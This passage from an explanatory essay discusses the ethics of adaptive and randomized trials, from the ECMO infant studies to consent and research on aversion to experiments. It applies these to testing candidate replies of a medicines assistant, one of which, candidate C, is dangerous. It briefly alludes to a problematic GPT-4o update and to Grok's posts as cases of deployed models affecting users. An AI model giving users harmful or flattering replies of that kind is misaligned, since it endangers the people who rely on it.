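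Berry's position relies on hospital records, which may have exaggerated the benefit. Ware's team had planned their trial on the assumption that 20% of babies would survive under conventional treatment, but six of the ten who received it did. With so few babies, the difference could be chance, and Berry pointed out that Michigan's patients were generally sicker. Later evidence supports ECMO. According to *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in pediatric congenital heart disease*, a review of four trials found that 77% of babies survived with it and 44% without it.

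The urn spared babies within the Michigan trial, but according to *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, the lopsided comparison it produced helped to motivate the second trial. The controversy also discouraged such designs for about 20 years. Similarly, if a selector abandons a candidate after very few trials, a regulator or another hospital might not accept the evidence and might repeat the experiment.

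Ware also objected that designs that shift the odds gradually can keep assigning an occasional patient to a treatment that already looks inferior for a long time, much as UCB keeps returning to poor candidates. The Boston rule instead ends the comparison at a point the researchers chose in advance.

### Asking people first

In both ECMO trials, investigators asked for consent only after assigning a treatment, and only from parents whose babies were to receive ECMO. This spared the other parents a frightening conversation about surgery that their child might never have, but it also meant they didn't know about the study. Two ethics boards approved the Boston design, though Ware conceded that withholding the information raised difficult questions.

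*An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that people in A/B tests on social media do not give consent and seldom know about the test. It describes the risk as usually minimal, but suggests that it may be better to seek consent or explain the test afterwards when the topic is sensitive or the test might deceive people.

The argument for consent is stronger when a trial can injure someone. The person who receives C's dose takes the risk, while later users benefit from the knowledge that C is dangerous. The same people can also face the risk repeatedly, because Uber's method assigns users rather than single sessions. Someone with a chronic illness who had 50 conversations under C would have about an 18% chance of serious harm. A user who knows about the trial can decline, or can watch for symptoms and report them, and those reports would also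 give the operator results sooner.

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI planned an opt-in "alpha" phase in which users would try some models before release. But volunteers may differ from other users. If they are mostly healthy adults who enjoy new technology, a trial on them will provide little evidence about parents with sick children. Users also cannot consent on behalf of a child who takes the dose or the people who read Grok's posts.

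### The reply that defaults are experiments too

Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, argue that giving everyone an untested policy, like an experiment run without consent, imposes unknown effects on people who never agreed to it. If neither of two options is known to be better, assigning half the people to each is no worse for their autonomy than choosing one for everyone. In a talk of the same title, Meyer (2019) said that health systems and similar organisations are often ethically obliged to test their own policies.

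The argument counts somewhat against candidate A. If the health service adopted A because referral sounded safe, it never asked users whether they would accept the risk of waiting until the pharmacy opened. But the argument holds only if both options are acceptable on current knowledge. It might justify randomly comparing A with B, but not testing C after a pharmacist has pointed out the danger.

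Across 16 studies with 5,873 participants, Meyer and colleagues found that people often approved of giving everyone either of two options but disapproved of an experiment to compare them. In one study, participants read about a hospital director who wanted to reduce infections by printing safety precautions on doctors' badges or on posters. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the appropriateness of badges at 3.93, posters at 4.35 and a random comparison at 2.74. In the four experiments whose comments the researchers analysed, 18% of those who read about a comparison complained about missing consent or notice, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy.

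Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, reply that people may disapprove of an experiment because they disapprove of one of the options it tests. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, 60% will object to a test that randomly gives people one or the other. They reanalysed seven of the nine scenarios by comparing ratings of each experiment with ratings of whichever option each person would like less, and the difference disappeared (3.48 for the experiment and 3.44 for the less-liked option). The original studies had asked each person about only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues had to estimate how the ratings of the two options were correlated.

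Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*, reported that people objected to experiments even when they approved of both options. However, Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* describes seven later studies, with small changes of wording and participants from more countries, in which only an exact replication reproduced the aversion to experiments.

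People's choices may differ from their moral judgements. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, asked members of the German public how to promote a scheme that replaces poor households' old refrigerators. Only 39% judged a random comparison of two methods to be the morally best choice. In a separate group, whose votes could decide what happened to 200 real households, 72% chose the comparison, as did 67% of 75 policymakers and practitioners. However, participants could later earn money by predicting the results, which gave them a reason to want the information, and an ineffective letter about a refrigerator would not injure anyone. The study therefore doesn't show that people would accept a trial of medicines.

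Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that removing the objectionable option can make an objectionable experiment acceptable. For the medicines assistant, that means removing C before any random assignment begins. The operator could then tell users that nobody knows whether A or B is better and ask for their help in finding out, much as the website Rethinking Clinical Trials suggests hospitals do with patients.
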